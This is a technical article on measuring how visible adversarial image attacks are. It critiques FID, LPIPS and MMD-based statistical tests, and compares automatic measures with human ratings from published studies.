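In this example, ruining one image moves its feature vector from (2, 0) to (−8, 0). The minimum cosine similarity falls to −1, but the average cosine similarity and FD barely change. Two separate clean samples of 10,000 images would have an average FD of about 0.0007, more than 20 times the change in FD caused by the ruined image.

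### A published reversal

Published results contain similar disagreements. In *DASH* (2025), presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026, Nafi, Rahaman and colleagues blended images from several existing attacks using learned weights. They scored the results with FID, the structural similarity index (SSIM) and LPIPS, a feature distance with weights fitted to human judgements. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (Zhang, Isola and colleagues, 2018) introduced LPIPS.

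LPIPS is closely related to cosine similarity. It rescales a network's responses at each position in a layer to length 1, then adds up the weighted squared differences between the two images' responses. If all the weights were 1, the squared difference at each position would equal 2(1 − cosine similarity). Lower LPIPS and FID values indicate greater similarity, as do higher SSIM values.

The table shows three comparisons from the paper. Sign Flip and RayS attack the target model by querying it, without access to its weights. The CIFAR-100 results, on small images in 100 categories, come from a model trained to resist attacks.

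| Dataset and target model | Attack | SSIM, out of 100 | LPIPS | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Sign Flip | 93.88 | 0.0025 | 57.58 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | RayS | 94.81 | 0.0109 | 30.09 |
| CIFAR-10, ViT | Sign Flip | 92.73 | 0.0034 | 63.57 |
| CIFAR-10, ViT | RayS | 95.15 | 0.0271 | 32.15 |
| CIFAR-100, robust model | DI-FGSM | 92.08 | 0.0168 | 54.93 |
| CIFAR-100, robust model | AdvAD | 83.18 | 0.0288 | 45.67 |

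On ResNet-18, Sign Flip's LPIPS is less than a quarter of RayS's, but its FID is almost twice as high. The same reversal occurs with the ViT model. It is unlikely to be due to chance, because the CIFAR-10 figures are averages over five separate sets of 1,000 images, and the gaps are many times larger than the variation between sets. A difference in success rate is also unlikely to explain the reversal on ResNet-18, where Sign Flip succeeded 95.3% of the time and RayS 94.8%.

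Whether a measure compares pairs or sets of images cannot fully explain these results. SSIM and LPIPS both compare pairs, but SSIM ranks RayS ahead of Sign Flip, as FID does. In the CIFAR-100 comparison, SSIM agrees with LPIPS instead and ranks DI-FGSM ahead of AdvAD.

The choice of network probably plays a part. Nafi and colleagues report an FID of only 6.77 for another attack, CW, on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They almost certainly used the source images as the reference set, because a comparison with different photographs would give a much higher score. Chen measured an FID of 58.6 even between two clean sets of 512 ImageNet images. If the CIFAR-10 tests used the same procedure, Gelbrich's bound implies that Sign Flip moved the Inception feature vectors by an average squared distance of at least about 57.5. The network behind LPIPS responded only weakly to the same changes.

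A reversal can also happen when both measures use the same features. Suppose the clean features have variances of 1 and no correlation, and one attack moves every vector by 0.5 in the same direction. The average squared distance and the FD are both 0.25. If another attack moves each vector by 1 in a random direction, the average squared distance is 1, but the FD is only about 0.10 because the movements largely cancel in the mean. A consistent change to every image can therefore raise the FD more than larger changes that differ from image to image. The published scores don't show whether this happened with Sign Flip.

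The choice of measure also affects the conclusions of *DASH*. The paper concludes from SSIM and FID scores that its own method is the least perceptible in the CIFAR-10 tests. On ResNet-18, however, the method's FID of 30.10 is practically the same as RayS's 30.09, and Sign Flip has a much lower LPIPS on both models.

### Choosing a measure by the question

A simple rule is to use a paired comparison for claims about how an attack changed individual images and a set comparison for claims about the collection as a whole.

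| Question | Suitable measure | What to report with it |
|---|---|---|
| Does each image look like its source? | LPIPS or feature cosine, using a network that the attack did not use | The size of the pixel change and the worst pairs |
| Does the collection have the same statistics as clean images? | FD with a named extractor, or FID, against clean images other than the sources | The real–real baseline |
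| Did the mix of colours change? | KL or Jensen–Shannon divergence between paired colour histograms | The number of bins and any smoothing |
| Did the classifier's probabilities change? | KL divergence between its outputs | The order of the outputs and the attack success rate |
| Does an image look natural without its source? | None of the three | Human ratings |

FID is a poor choice for the first question. *Latent Magic* (Zheng, 2023) gives the example of an attack on the Inception network itself, where FID partly measures how well the attack disrupted its features. Zheng extends the objection to LPIPS. The concern about misleading the network does apply there, but LPIPS compares pairs of images, not distributions as Zheng states.

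Zheng proposes a single score that combines the loss of accuracy with the loss of SSIM. This makes attacks easy to rank, but a weak attack with small changes could get the same score as a strong attack with large ones. Reporting closeness and attack success separately avoids this ambiguity.

### What a set average hides

Attacks that distribute their changes differently can have the same average over a set of images. Suppose two attacks each alter 4,000 images whose features are uncorrelated and each have a variance of 1. One attack moves every feature vector by 0.5 in the same direction. The other moves only ten vectors, all close to the mean, by 10 in that direction and leaves the remaining 3,990 unchanged. The average squared distance between paired clean and adversarial vectors is 0.25 for both attacks, but the FD is 0.25 for the first and only about 0.014 for the second.

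The attack that ruined ten images seems much closer to the clean set when measured by FD. This may be a fair description of the whole collection, since 99.75% of its images are untouched, but it doesn't reflect how badly the other ten are damaged. If those ten were also the only images that fooled the model, the low FD would be almost useless for judging how the successful attacks look. As with average cosines, researchers should report the successful images and the worst pairs separately, and show those images. For images generated without a source, they can instead show the ones whose feature vectors are furthest from their nearest clean neighbours.

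## Testing whether the difference exceeds chance

A real–real baseline is the distance between two clean samples, and it varies from one pair of samples to another. Suppose 512 adversarial images have an FID of 62 against a clean reference set, and the baseline is 58.6. If nearly all pairs of clean samples score between 58 and 59, a score of 62 is well outside the normal range, but if they score anywhere from 50 to 67, the 3.4-point difference could easily be due to chance. A statistical test compares the observed distance with its null distribution, which is the spread of values the distance takes when both sets come from the same distribution.

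### Shuffling the labels

Researchers with plenty of clean images could estimate the null distribution by drawing many pairs of clean samples. A permutation test needs only the two sets at hand:

1. Compute the distance between the adversarial set and the clean set.
2. Pool all the images, shuffle them and divide them into two new sets of the original sizes.
3. Compute the distance between the new sets.
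4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, for example 499.
5. Count the shuffles that gave a distance at least as large as the observed one.

If r of R shuffles did so, the p-value is

p = (1 + r) / (1 + R)

If none of 499 shuffles reaches the observed distance, p is 1/500, or 0.002. If 24 of them do, p is 25/500, or 0.05. The 1 added to both counts is for the real division, which is also one of the possible divisions. Researchers conventionally reject the hypothesis that the two sets come from the same distribution when p is 0.05 or less.

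With very few images, one can list every division instead of shuffling. Suppose a feature has the values 1, 2 and 3 in three clean images and 4, 5 and 6 in three adversarial ones, and the distance is the absolute difference between the means. There are 20 ways to divide the six images into two labeled sets of three. Only the real division and the same division with the labels swapped give a distance as large as 3, so p is 2/20, or 0.10. With three images per set, p cannot reach 0.05 for this distance, even when the sets don't overlap. With four per set, the smallest possible p is 2/70, or about 0.03.

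The method works because, if both sets come from the same distribution and the images are independent, the labels "clean" and "adversarial" are arbitrary, and every division is as likely as the real one. This property is called exchangeability. Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026) use it in *USAD* to prove that their permutation tests raise false alarms at no more than the chosen rate, however many shuffles they use. Chen checked this by comparing two separate samples of 200 clean CIFAR-10 images 500 times. At the 0.05 level, the test rejected 4.8% of the time, close to the expected 5%.

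A useful test needs high power, the share of real differences it detects, as well as a low false alarm rate. The low rate alone is not enough, because a test that never reports a difference has no false alarms. Power depends on the number of images, the size of the difference and the distance used in step 1.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

FID can serve as the distance, but it is zero for any two sets whose features have the same mean and covariance. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is the more common choice, and with a suitable kernel it has no such blind spot. A kernel k is a function that scores the similarity of two images. The Gaussian kernel gives 1 for identical images and falls towards 0 as their vectors u and v move apart:

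k(u, v) = exp(−‖u − v‖² / 2σ²)

The vectors may hold pixels or features, and σ, the bandwidth, sets how quickly similarity fades. MMD then compares the similarity within the sets with the similarity between them:

MMD² = E[k(c₁, c₂)] + E[k(a₁, a₂)] − 2E[k(c, a)]

Here E is an average, c, c₁ and c₂ are randomly chosen clean images, and a, a₁ and a₂ are randomly chosen adversarial ones. If the two sets have the same distribution, an image is on average as similar to members of the other set as to members of its own, and the terms cancel. For characteristic kernels, which include the Gaussian, MMD is zero only when the distributions are identical.

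For example, let one feature equal 0 and 1 in two clean images and 2 and 3 in two adversarial ones, with σ = 1. The similarity within each set is 0.61, and the average similarity between the sets is 0.22, so MMD² is 0.61 + 0.61 − 0.44, or about 0.77. With σ = 0.1, every similarity is practically zero and so is MMD². With σ = 100, every similarity is almost 1, so MMD² is small and reflects mainly the difference between the two means. A badly chosen bandwidth can therefore hide a difference that the kernel could in principle detect.

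Some papers also report Kernel Inception Distance (KID), which is MMD on Inception features with a polynomial kernel of degree three. For two clean samples of any size, the usual KID estimate averages zero, whereas FID averages above zero. Individual KID estimates can therefore be slightly negative. But the polynomial kernel is not characteristic, so KID can't detect a difference that leaves the first three moments of the features unchanged.

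### An early success that did not carry over

Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, used MMD to compare adversarial inputs with ordinary ones. They tested it on handwritten digits from MNIST, Android apps from a malware collection and medical data. The test needed between 10 and 100 inputs to detect an adversarial set, and 50 were often enough. It could not identify individual adversarial inputs, because a single input gives very little information about the distribution it came from.

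They also argued that the difference had to exist, because the classifier would label adversarial inputs correctly if they followed the distribution it had learned. But this argument has little to do with tampering, because a set of unaltered photographs chosen because a classifier mislabels them would also differ from the clean set in this sense.

The result did not hold up on photographs. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner re-examined the test later in 2017 and found that it usually failed to tell adversarial images from clean ones, as Gao, Liu and colleagues (2021) recount in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks*. Gao and colleagues repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 with six attacks, and the test failed again. They then asked whether the two kinds of image share a distribution or whether the test was too weak, and found three faults in how earlier researchers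 had used it.

### Why the first tests failed

One fault was the Gaussian kernel on pixels, which treats all differences between images alike. For photographs with a pixel standard deviation of 0.23, as in the cosine similarity example, the average squared difference between two unrelated photographs is about 0.106 per colour value. Moving every value in one of them by 8/255 raises this by less than 1%, to about 0.107, so the ordinary variation between photographs hides the attack.

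Gao and colleagues replaced this kernel with one that also uses features from the classifier under attack:

k(u, v) = [(1 − w) s(u, v) + w] · q(u, v)

Here s is a Gaussian kernel on the features just before the classifier's final layer, q is a Gaussian kernel on the images themselves, and w is a weight between 0 and 1. The features make the attack easier to detect, while w and q keep the kernel characteristic, so the test can still detect differences that the features don't capture.

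Earlier researchers had also neglected to tune the bandwidth. Gao and colleagues chose w and the two bandwidths to maximize the estimated MMD² divided by its standard deviation, which approximately maximizes the test's power. They tuned on 500 clean and 500 adversarial images and ran the test on different images, because tuning and testing on the same images would favour differences that exist only in that sample.

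The remaining fault was assuming that adversarial images are independent of one another. For example, an attacker might make four adversarial images from each photograph. A set of 500 such images would come from only 125 photographs, so it would vary less than 500 independent images. This could make the set look unusual and cause a false alarm even if the attack changed nothing. Gao and colleagues also suspected dependence when an attacker alters the classifier's training photographs.

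They tested both cases with a dependence score called HSIC, which rose by 13% to 14% at the largest perturbation budget. This increase is weak evidence of dependence because their estimate is positive even for independent images, and it grows as images move further apart, which larger perturbations also cause. The false alarm rate of an ordinary MMD test with a tuned bandwidth is stronger evidence, since it exceeded the nominal 5% in both cases.

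Their remedy was the wild bootstrap, which estimates the null distribution without shuffling. It gives the images in a sequence random multipliers, each of which carries over part of the one before:

W_t = e^(−1/l) · W_(t−1) + √(1 − e^(−2/l)) · z_t

Here z_t is fresh random noise, and l sets how long the carry-over lasts. The method multiplies each term in the MMD estimate by the multipliers of the two images involved, sums the terms and repeats this with new multipliers. It brought the false alarm rate back to normal. But Gao and colleagues set l to 0.2, the value that worked best on clean images. At that setting each multiplier keeps less than 1% of the previous one, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from allowing for dependence. Images also have no natural order, so copies of one photograph may be far apart in the sequence.

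Gao and colleagues evaluated the complete test, called SAMMD, by attacking classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, the house-number dataset, with budgets from 6/255 to 20/255. Five of the six attacks use the classifier's gradients, and the sixth, Square, only queries its output scores. With 500 images per set and a budget of 8/255, SAMMD had the highest power of the tests compared for all six attacks. Its false alarm rate was 5.3% on SVHN and 4.9% on Tiny-ImageNet. It also worked when the features came from a different classifier than the one under attack.

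Zhou and colleagues later measured SAMMD's power on much smaller sets. Against PGD on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 4/255, it detected 29% of adversarial sets of ten images and 83% of sets of 50.

### When the clean set contains the sources

Dependence between the two sets causes the opposite problem. Attack papers often compare adversarial images with the clean images they were made from, so both sets show the same subjects. Shuffling puts both images of many pairs in the same set, so the shuffled sets show different subjects. This makes the shuffled distances too large, and the observed distance looks small by comparison.

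Suppose three source images have feature values of 0, 10 and 20, and an attack raises each by 1, to 1, 11 and 21. Of the 20 ways to divide these six values into two groups of three, 14 give a difference in means of at least 1, the difference observed. So p is 0.70, even though the attack moved every image in the same direction. Adding more pairs doesn't fix this, because the test still compares the shift with the variation among subjects.

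*Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness* (Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne, 2026) shows the effect in real data. It used MMD with 1,000 shuffles to compare small networks' features for 1,000 clean MNIST digits and for altered copies of the same digits. In networks with no defence, a single-step attack at 4/255 lowered accuracy from 89.3% to 80.6%, but the average p-value was 0.918. In networks trained to resist one type of attack, a stronger attack of that type lowered accuracy from 90.9% to 82.1%, and the average p-value was 0.997.

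If a test's assumptions hold and the sets share a distribution, its p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. Values that cluster near 1 mean that almost every shuffle produced sets further apart than the real ones, which shared sources would cause. Ismalej and colleagues interpret a p-value near 1 as meaning the attack left the features "essentially unchanged". This is a reasonable description, because the features moved little compared with the differences between digits, but it is not a valid test of whether the attack changed their distribution. Large changes can still overcome the bias. At 16/255, the single-step attack on the undefended networks gave p-values below 0.001.

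Splitting the source images at random, as sFID does, then attacking one half and comparing the results with the clean images in the other half fixes this problem. Making only one adversarial image per source also removes the dependence within the adversarial set. The test has less power, however, because each set has half as many images.

The two halves also need the same selection rules. If researchers keep only the images on which the attack succeeded, the adversarial set will contain more of the subjects that are easy to attack, and the test may detect this difference in subjects instead of the changes made by the attack. One solution is to attack the second half as well and keep the clean versions of only the images on which the attack succeeded.

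Researchers interested in the pairs themselves can keep each pair together and randomly swap its two labels. In the example with three pairs, this gives only eight arrangements and a smallest possible p-value of 0.25, but ten pairs that all shifted by 1 would give a p-value of 2/1,024, or about 0.002. The test checks whether the attack has any consistent effect on the feature. With enough pairs, it will detect one for almost any attack.

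### Too little or too much spread

MMD can in principle detect a change in spread, but it often needs many images to do so. Chen explains that MMD in effect adds the two sets' deviations from the average similarity in a shuffled set, and these can cancel. For example, if the average similarity between two images in a shuffled set is 0.50, an attack that makes its images more alike might leave the clean set at 0.45 and the adversarial set at 0.55. The deviations, −0.05 and +0.05, add to zero, but subtracting them gives −0.10, a clear signal. Opposite deviations like these become more common as the number of features grows.

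Chen's test, ZID, therefore uses both the sum and the difference. It computes each with three definitions of similarity, which gives six statistics. The definitions are a graph that links similar images and ranks the links, a Gaussian kernel whose bandwidth is the median distance between images, and another Gaussian kernel with 17.5% of that bandwidth.

ZID rescales each statistic by its mean and spread under shuffling and converts it to a tail probability, which is small when the statistic is extreme. It then sorts the six probabilities, multiplies the smallest by 6, the next by 6/2, the next by 6/3 and so on, and takes the smallest product. The score is the negative logarithm of that product. One extreme statistic is enough to produce a high score. For example, if one tail probability is 0.0001 and the other five are 0.5, the smallest product is 0.0006 and the score is 7.4. A permutation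 test then recomputes the score for every shuffle to obtain a p-value.

The sign of the differences shows whether the tested set has too little spread (negative) or too much (positive). ZID reports a direction only if the difference statistics are large enough compared with their values under shuffling and the clearest of them have the same sign. For images from a diffusion model that used 15 steps per image, the clearest statistics had different signs, so ZID gave no direction.

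Chen compared ZID with 12 other measures on the same eight kinds of change to CIFAR-10 features used to test FID's ranking. ZID detected every kind of change at least 70% of the time, while each of the other measures detected at least one kind 8% of the time or less. In a separate test that moved all features 5% closer to their mean, ZID detected the change 97% of the time and FID 8%. More specialized measures can still do better on the changes they suit. For example, KID detected a simple shift 97% of the time, compared with 91% for ZID. These experiments used altered features and generated pictures, so ZID's power to detect ordinary adversarial attacks has yet to be measured.

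Zhou and colleagues tested attacks and also found that MMD can miss differences in spread. In their data, adversarial sets had clearly more varied features than clean sets, but the MMD values of the two largely overlapped. They propose two other statistics and combine them in USAD. Variance discrepancy (VD) is the squared difference between the spreads of the two sets, measured with a kernel. Perturbation-based covariance discrepancy (PCD) adds random noise to each image several times, measures how its features vary, and uses MMD to compare these patterns between the sets.

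VD and USAD detected every set of ten adversarial images made with PGD at 4/255. The table shows how often each test rejected sets of 50 images that included some clean ones.

| Clean images in the tested set | SAMMD | PCD | VD | USAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 40% | 34% | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| 80% | 5% | 7% | 78% | 35% |
| All | 4% | 6% | 6% | 4% |

The false alarm rates, in the last row, are all close to 5%. With ten adversarial images among 50, VD alone did much better than the combined test, because PCD contributed almost nothing. Combining statistics reduces the risk of relying on a weak one, but the combined test can be less sensitive than the best statistic alone. Researchers need to choose the test before seeing the results, since trying several and reporting the smallest p-value raises the false alarm rate.

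MMD is also used as a training objective. The defence in *One Stone, Two Birds* (2025) first tunes MMD for statistical power. It then trains a denoiser, a network that cleans up images, to minimize the MMD between clean and adversarial images while keeping the classifier's answers correct. A low MMD after this training is partly a result of minimizing it directly.

### Detectable and visible differences

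A p-value above 0.05 does not show that adversarial images are close to clean ones. Gao and colleagues go too far when they write that two samples are from the same distribution if the p-value is above the threshold. SAMMD, for example, rejected only 5% of the sets in which one image in five was adversarial, hardly more than its false alarm rate on clean sets. To claim that the images are close, researchers would have to set a tolerance in advance and show that the distance lies within it, as Fazlija and colleagues require for human ratings.

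A p-value depends on the number of images as well as the distance between the sets, so a small p-value doesn't necessarily mean the sets are far apart. With the same attack and budget, SAMMD's detection rate rose from 29% to 83% when the sets grew from 10 images to 50. The p-values of two attacks are comparable only if they come from the same test and the same number of images.

Rejecting the null hypothesis shows that the two sets differ in some property that the test measures. Zhou and colleagues point out that harmless changes in the data can also cause rejection, so it doesn't show that an attack took place. It also doesn't show that anyone could see the difference. Their tests detected ten images altered by at most 4/255, half the usual limit, using features from the classifier that the attack was designed to mislead.

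The property may be invisible to people. Suppose a program lowers every odd colour value in a set of photographs by one, on a scale of 0 to 255. With four of these photographs and four untouched ones, a permutation test on the share of odd values could detect the difference at a p-value of about 0.03.

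## How the measures compare with human ratings

Researchers have to ask people whether they notice the differences that these measures and tests detect. In the SCOOTER study, Fazlija and colleagues collected 34,600 ratings from 346 people for six unrestricted attacks and computed automatic measures for the same attacks. These include an FD and LPIPS, which is closely related to feature cosine similarity. They don't include cosine similarity itself or KL divergence, so the study gives at most indirect evidence about those two.

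### Six attacks on one scale

All six attacks altered the same 2,966 ImageNet photographs to fool a ResNet-50 classifier trained to resist pixel changes of up to 4/255. The researchers chose photographs that the classifier labelled correctly, showing a single ImageNet object and no obvious edits such as watermarks or filters. SemAdv shifts the hue and saturation of a whole photograph, while cAdv and Natural Color Fool (NCF) recolour separate regions. DiffAttack, AdvPP and ACA use diffusion models. Fooling the robust classifier may have required cruder changes than the attacks' original papers show, so the same attacks might get better ratings against an undefended classifier.

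Each person rated 50 clean photographs and 50 adversarial images from one attack. They rated the images one at a time, on a scale from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). The software picked the images at random, so raters usually could not compare an adversarial image with its source.

The researchers based their 0.2-point margin on simulated panels of 50 raters, whose average rating of clean photographs differed from the overall average by up to about 0.2 points. An attack passes if it has two significant results: one showing that people rate its images no more than 0.2 points above the clean ones, and one showing that they rate its images no more than 0.2 points below. All six attacks met the first requirement but not the second.

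The table lists the attacks from best to worst rating. Its last two columns compare adversarial and clean images using DINOv2 features, and lower values mean greater similarity.

| Attack | Successful images (approx.) | Adversarial rating | Clean rating | FD | Kernel distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | 241 | −0.519 | 0.587 | 1,865 | 0.049 |
| SemAdv | 422 | −1.063 | 0.921 | 1,329 | 0.041 |
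| ACA | 1,270 | −1.155 | 0.715 | 793 | 0.235 |
| DiffAttack | 1,341 | −1.386 | 1.000 | 696 | 0.408 |
| cAdv | 914 | −1.674 | 0.919 | 548 | 0.074 |
| NCF | 2,735 | −1.687 | 1.029 | 147 | 0.067 |

Even AdvPP's images scored 1.106 points below the clean photographs, more than five times the margin. In a separate experiment, the GA-DMI-FSA attack had a slightly smaller gap of 1.006 points but fooled the classifier on only 108 of the 2,966 photographs.

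The clean photographs scored lower in the AdvPP and ACA experiments, although they came from the same pool. More convincing adversarial images apparently made people doubt the real ones too. The gap between the clean and adversarial ratings is therefore worth reporting alongside the adversarial rating. ACA does slightly better than SemAdv when judged by this gap.

### An FD ranking in reverse

The six attacks' order by human rating is exactly the reverse of their order by FD. NCF has the worst human rating and the best FD, while AdvPP has the best rating and the worst FD. If the two rankings were unrelated, the chance of an exact reversal would be 1 in 720.

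Fazlija and colleagues call NCF's low FD "especially alarming" because researchers commonly use the Inception version, FID, to judge realism. They conclude that automatic measures can't replace human ratings. They also consider measures of individual images more suitable for judging realism than distances between whole sets.

They see the reversal as further support for an earlier, much larger study of generated images. In *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023) tested 41 image generators with 1,036 participants, who gave over 207,000 answers. Each participant judged 200 images as real or fake, half of them real and half from a single generator. The researchers scored each generator by its human error rate, the share of wrong answers, which would be 50% if people were guessing.

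Outside CIFAR-10, no common measure based on Inception features correlated strongly with the human error rate. On ImageNet, for example, StyleGAN-XL, a GAN, had a better (lower) FID than LDM, a diffusion model, at 2.91 against 4.29. But people misjudged only 15.3% of the images in the StyleGAN-XL test, compared with 30.9% for LDM. Stein and colleagues also mapped which parts of a picture influenced FID most, and in portraits these usually lay outside the face.

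To fix this, the researchers kept the Fréchet distance but changed the feature extractor. With DINOv2 features, FD generally followed the human error rate. A low score still depended on variety as well as realism. For example, the diffusion model DiT-XL-2 had a worse DINOv2 score with a setting that made its images more convincing but less varied.

The two studies therefore agree less than they first appear to. Stein and colleagues recommended FD with DINOv2, but that combination ranked the six attacks backwards. This may be because DINOv2 works well for generated images but badly for altered photographs. The number of images may also have contributed, since the earlier study used 50,000 real and 50,000 generated images for every FD.

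### Larger sets, lower scores

The SCOOTER sets were much smaller and differed greatly in size. The paper's description indicates that each FD used only the images on which the attack had succeeded, so NCF had about eleven times as many images as AdvPP. Sampling error inflates FD in small sets, so this difference favours NCF.

The inflation could be large. The version of DINOv2 that Stein and colleagues recommend, ViT-L/14, gives 1,024 features. If those features were Gaussian and uncorrelated, each with a variance of 1, then 241 unaltered images would have an average FD of about 1,090 against a very large clean reference set, and 2,735 unaltered images would average about 100. Real features are correlated and have different variances, so these figures are not estimates for AdvPP and NCF, but they show that set size alone can produce a tenfold difference.

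NCF has a further advantage if the reference set was all 2,966 clean photographs, as it seems to have been. NCF succeeded on 92% of them and AdvPP on 8%. If neither attack had changed any pixels, NCF's images would be nearly the same set as the reference, so its FD would be close to zero. AdvPP's 241 images could cover at most 241 of the nearly 1,000 categories, so its FD would be well above zero.

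The paper gives no rank correlations across the six attacks, but readers can calculate them from its published figures. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

| Rankings compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Low FD and good human rating | −1.00 |
| More images and low FD | 0.83 |
| More images and poor human rating | 0.83 |
| Low kernel distance and good human rating | 0.43 |
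| Low kernel distance and low FD | −0.43 |

Attacks that succeeded more often tended to produce worse-looking images. They also supplied more images, which lowers FD. Set size could therefore explain much of why the worse-looking images had lower FD, even if FD were insensitive to how images look.

Kernel distance, which is KID computed with DINOv2 features instead of Inception ones, offers a check because, like KID, it has no built-in penalty for small sets. Stein and colleagues' formula leaves out the comparison of each image with itself, which makes the estimate unbiased for independent samples, even when the sets differ in size. Fazlija and colleagues used the earlier study's software, which presumably follows this formula.

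The samples are not fully independent, because the clean set includes the source images. But for every attack, only one in 2,966 pairs between the sets contains an adversarial image and its own source, so this overlap doesn't favour the larger sets. Small sets still give noisier values. *Maximum Mean Discrepancy with Unequal Sample Sizes via Generalized U-Statistics* (2025) explains that this noise is harder to analyse when the sets differ in size, because the standard theory for sets of equal size doesn't apply directly.

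Replacing FD with kernel distance changes the correlation with the human ranking from −1 to 0.43. This is weak evidence of agreement, because a random ranking of six attacks would do at least as well about one time in five. If the attacks are ranked by the gap between clean and adversarial ratings, the correlation is 0.20 for kernel distance and −0.94 for FD. The reversal therefore depends on which distance the researchers choose. With 50,000 images per set, Stein and colleagues found that FD and kernel distance ranked generators in nearly the same order, so their disagreement here also suggests a problem with the small, unequal sets.

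Set size can't explain all of the results, because cAdv has a lower FD than DiffAttack and ACA despite having fewer images. cAdv and NCF also have much lower kernel distances than those two attacks, although people rated their recoloured images worst. DINOv2 may be less sensitive to strange colours than to altered objects and textures. The main warning from Fazlija and colleagues therefore still holds, as NCF scores well on both distances even though people easily recognize its images as modified.

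### A rerun with equal sets

The images and ratings are public, so anyone can repeat the comparison without recruiting new raters. For a fair comparison, they would draw 241 successful images at random from each attack, compare them with 241 clean photographs other than their sources, and repeat the draw many times.

If FD still ranked the attacks in reverse, unequal set sizes could no longer be the reason, and the features would be the more likely cause. If the FD ranking moved towards the kernel distance ranking, set size would be the more likely cause. The attacks might also become impossible to separate, because FD has a large sampling error with sets of 241 images. Larger sets would require more work, since at AdvPP's success rate of 8.1%, obtaining 2,000 successful images would take about 24,600 photographs.

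To help explain the published scores, researchers could do a second calculation, replacing each successful adversarial image with its unaltered source and recomputing FD against the full clean set. If AdvPP's 241 source images scored 1,700, for example, the attack itself would account for little of the published 1,865. Neither calculation would show whether the result holds for attacks other than these six.

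### Measures of individual images

Fazlija and colleagues also tested whether automatic measures can identify the more convincing images among those made by the same attack. They took 15 measures that compare an image with its source, including SSIM and LPIPS, and correlated each measure's scores with the images' average human ratings. TOPIQ, a network trained to predict human judgements of image quality, correlated most consistently with the ratings.

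The table shows the rank correlations. The number of ratings per image follows from the number of raters and rated images.

| Attack | Ratings per image | TOPIQ | Best of the 15 measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemAdv | 8.8 | 0.459 | 0.459 (TOPIQ) |
| DiffAttack | 2.2 | 0.267 | 0.267 (TOPIQ) |
| ACA | 2.3 | 0.135 | 0.135 (TOPIQ) |
| NCF | 1.7 | 0.127 | 0.149 (PSNR) |
| AdvPP | 10.4 | 0.097 | 0.097 (TOPIQ) |
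| cAdv | 3.4 | −0.057 | 0.169 (PieAPP) |

TOPIQ exceeded 0.3 for only one attack. PSNR, a simple function of the squared pixel differences, had the highest value for NCF, and PieAPP, another trained network, had the highest for cAdv. No correlation for LPIPS can exceed the figure in the last column. Because LPIPS is so close to feature cosine similarity, this is a reason to doubt that feature cosine similarity would do much better, although the study didn't test it.

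Some of these correlations are probably low because the ratings are noisy. An average of two people's ratings is an unreliable guide to how an image looks, so even a perfect measure couldn't correlate strongly with it. For NCF, most ratings are also close to the bottom of the scale, which leaves little variation to predict. Neither explanation works well for AdvPP, because its images had more than ten ratings each and an average in the middle of the scale. Even so, none of the 15 measures reached a correlation of 0.1 for AdvPP.

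A more important difference may be that these measures all use the source image, which the raters normally didn't see. A believable recolouring can therefore get a poor score, while a small smear across a face may barely change the score but still let raters tell that the image was altered.

The results don't show that measures of individual images are better than distances between sets of images. Ranking the six attacks by average TOPIQ score gives a correlation of 0.37 with the human ranking, slightly lower than the 0.43 for kernel distance. Six attacks are too few for that difference to be meaningful.

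### A language model as a rater

In the study, GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, also rated every image on the same scale without seeing its source. Its average ratings ranked the attacks much as people did, with a correlation of 0.77, higher than for FD, kernel distance or TOPIQ. Rating 2,966 images this way would cost under $5, compared with about £215 for a study with human raters.

GPT-4o ranked the attacks much as people did, but it greatly overrated the realism of the most convincing one, AdvPP. It gave AdvPP's images an average of +0.50, on the "real" side of the scale, while people gave them −0.52, and it rated only 29% of them as modified. GPT-4o is now an old model, so researchers who want to use a current one would need to check it against the published human ratings first.

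### Reporting several measures and whole curves

Since no single measure reliably matches human judgement, researchers can report several with different weaknesses. Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use nine in *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization*. Six of them, including PSNR, LPIPS and TOPIQ, compare each adversarial image with its source. Two score the adversarial image alone, which brings them closer to measuring how natural it looks, and the ninth is FID.

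Listing the results separately is better than combining them into a total, because adding up scores doesn't correct an error that several of them share. Fazlija and colleagues converted eight measures into ranking points and added them up. NCF came first with 31 of a possible 40 points, although people rated its images worst.

Dai and colleagues also vary the perturbation budget from 2/255 to 32/255 and plot image quality against attack success rate. They study transfer attacks, which create images using one model and then try them on others. At a fixed budget of 16/255, the attacks that succeed more often produce worse-looking images. At the same success rate, however, the stronger attacks score better on almost all of the measures.

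An invented example shows how both results can be true. At a budget of 16/255, a strong attack succeeds 90% of the time with an LPIPS of 0.20, and a weak one succeeds 50% of the time with an LPIPS of 0.12. The weak attack seems less visible at that budget. If the strong attack needs a budget of 6/255 to succeed 50% of the time, and its LPIPS is then 0.08, it is less visible than the weak attack at the same success rate.

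Ntrougkas, Mezaris and Patras (2026), in *Counter-DECEIVR*, use the same approach for counterfactual images. Their method edits a fake face until a deepfake detector classifies it as real. They vary the strength of the edits and plot FID against a score from −1 to 1, which is high when changing a few pixels reverses the detector's decision. They point out that the best FID here is above zero, which would mean the images were unedited, but below the very high values that occur when edits ruin them.

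The paper also includes a table with one result per method, chosen from the part of each curve where FID is between 10 and 30. For one detector and dataset, the paper's method scores 0.815 at an FID of 18.65, and a fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion scores 0.437 at 18.73. The comparison is fair because the two FIDs are almost equal. Another method in the same group, ACE, scores −0.095 at 27.96, so readers need the full curves to compare it with the others at the same FID.

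Changes to adversarial images should ideally be invisible to people, so a smaller distance is better at any given success rate. A distance reported without a success rate can mislead, because an attack that leaves the image unchanged gets a perfect score. In the SCOOTER results, NCF fooled the classifier on 92% of the photographs and AdvPP on 8%, each at a single setting, so the ratings don't show which attack would look better if both succeeded equally often.

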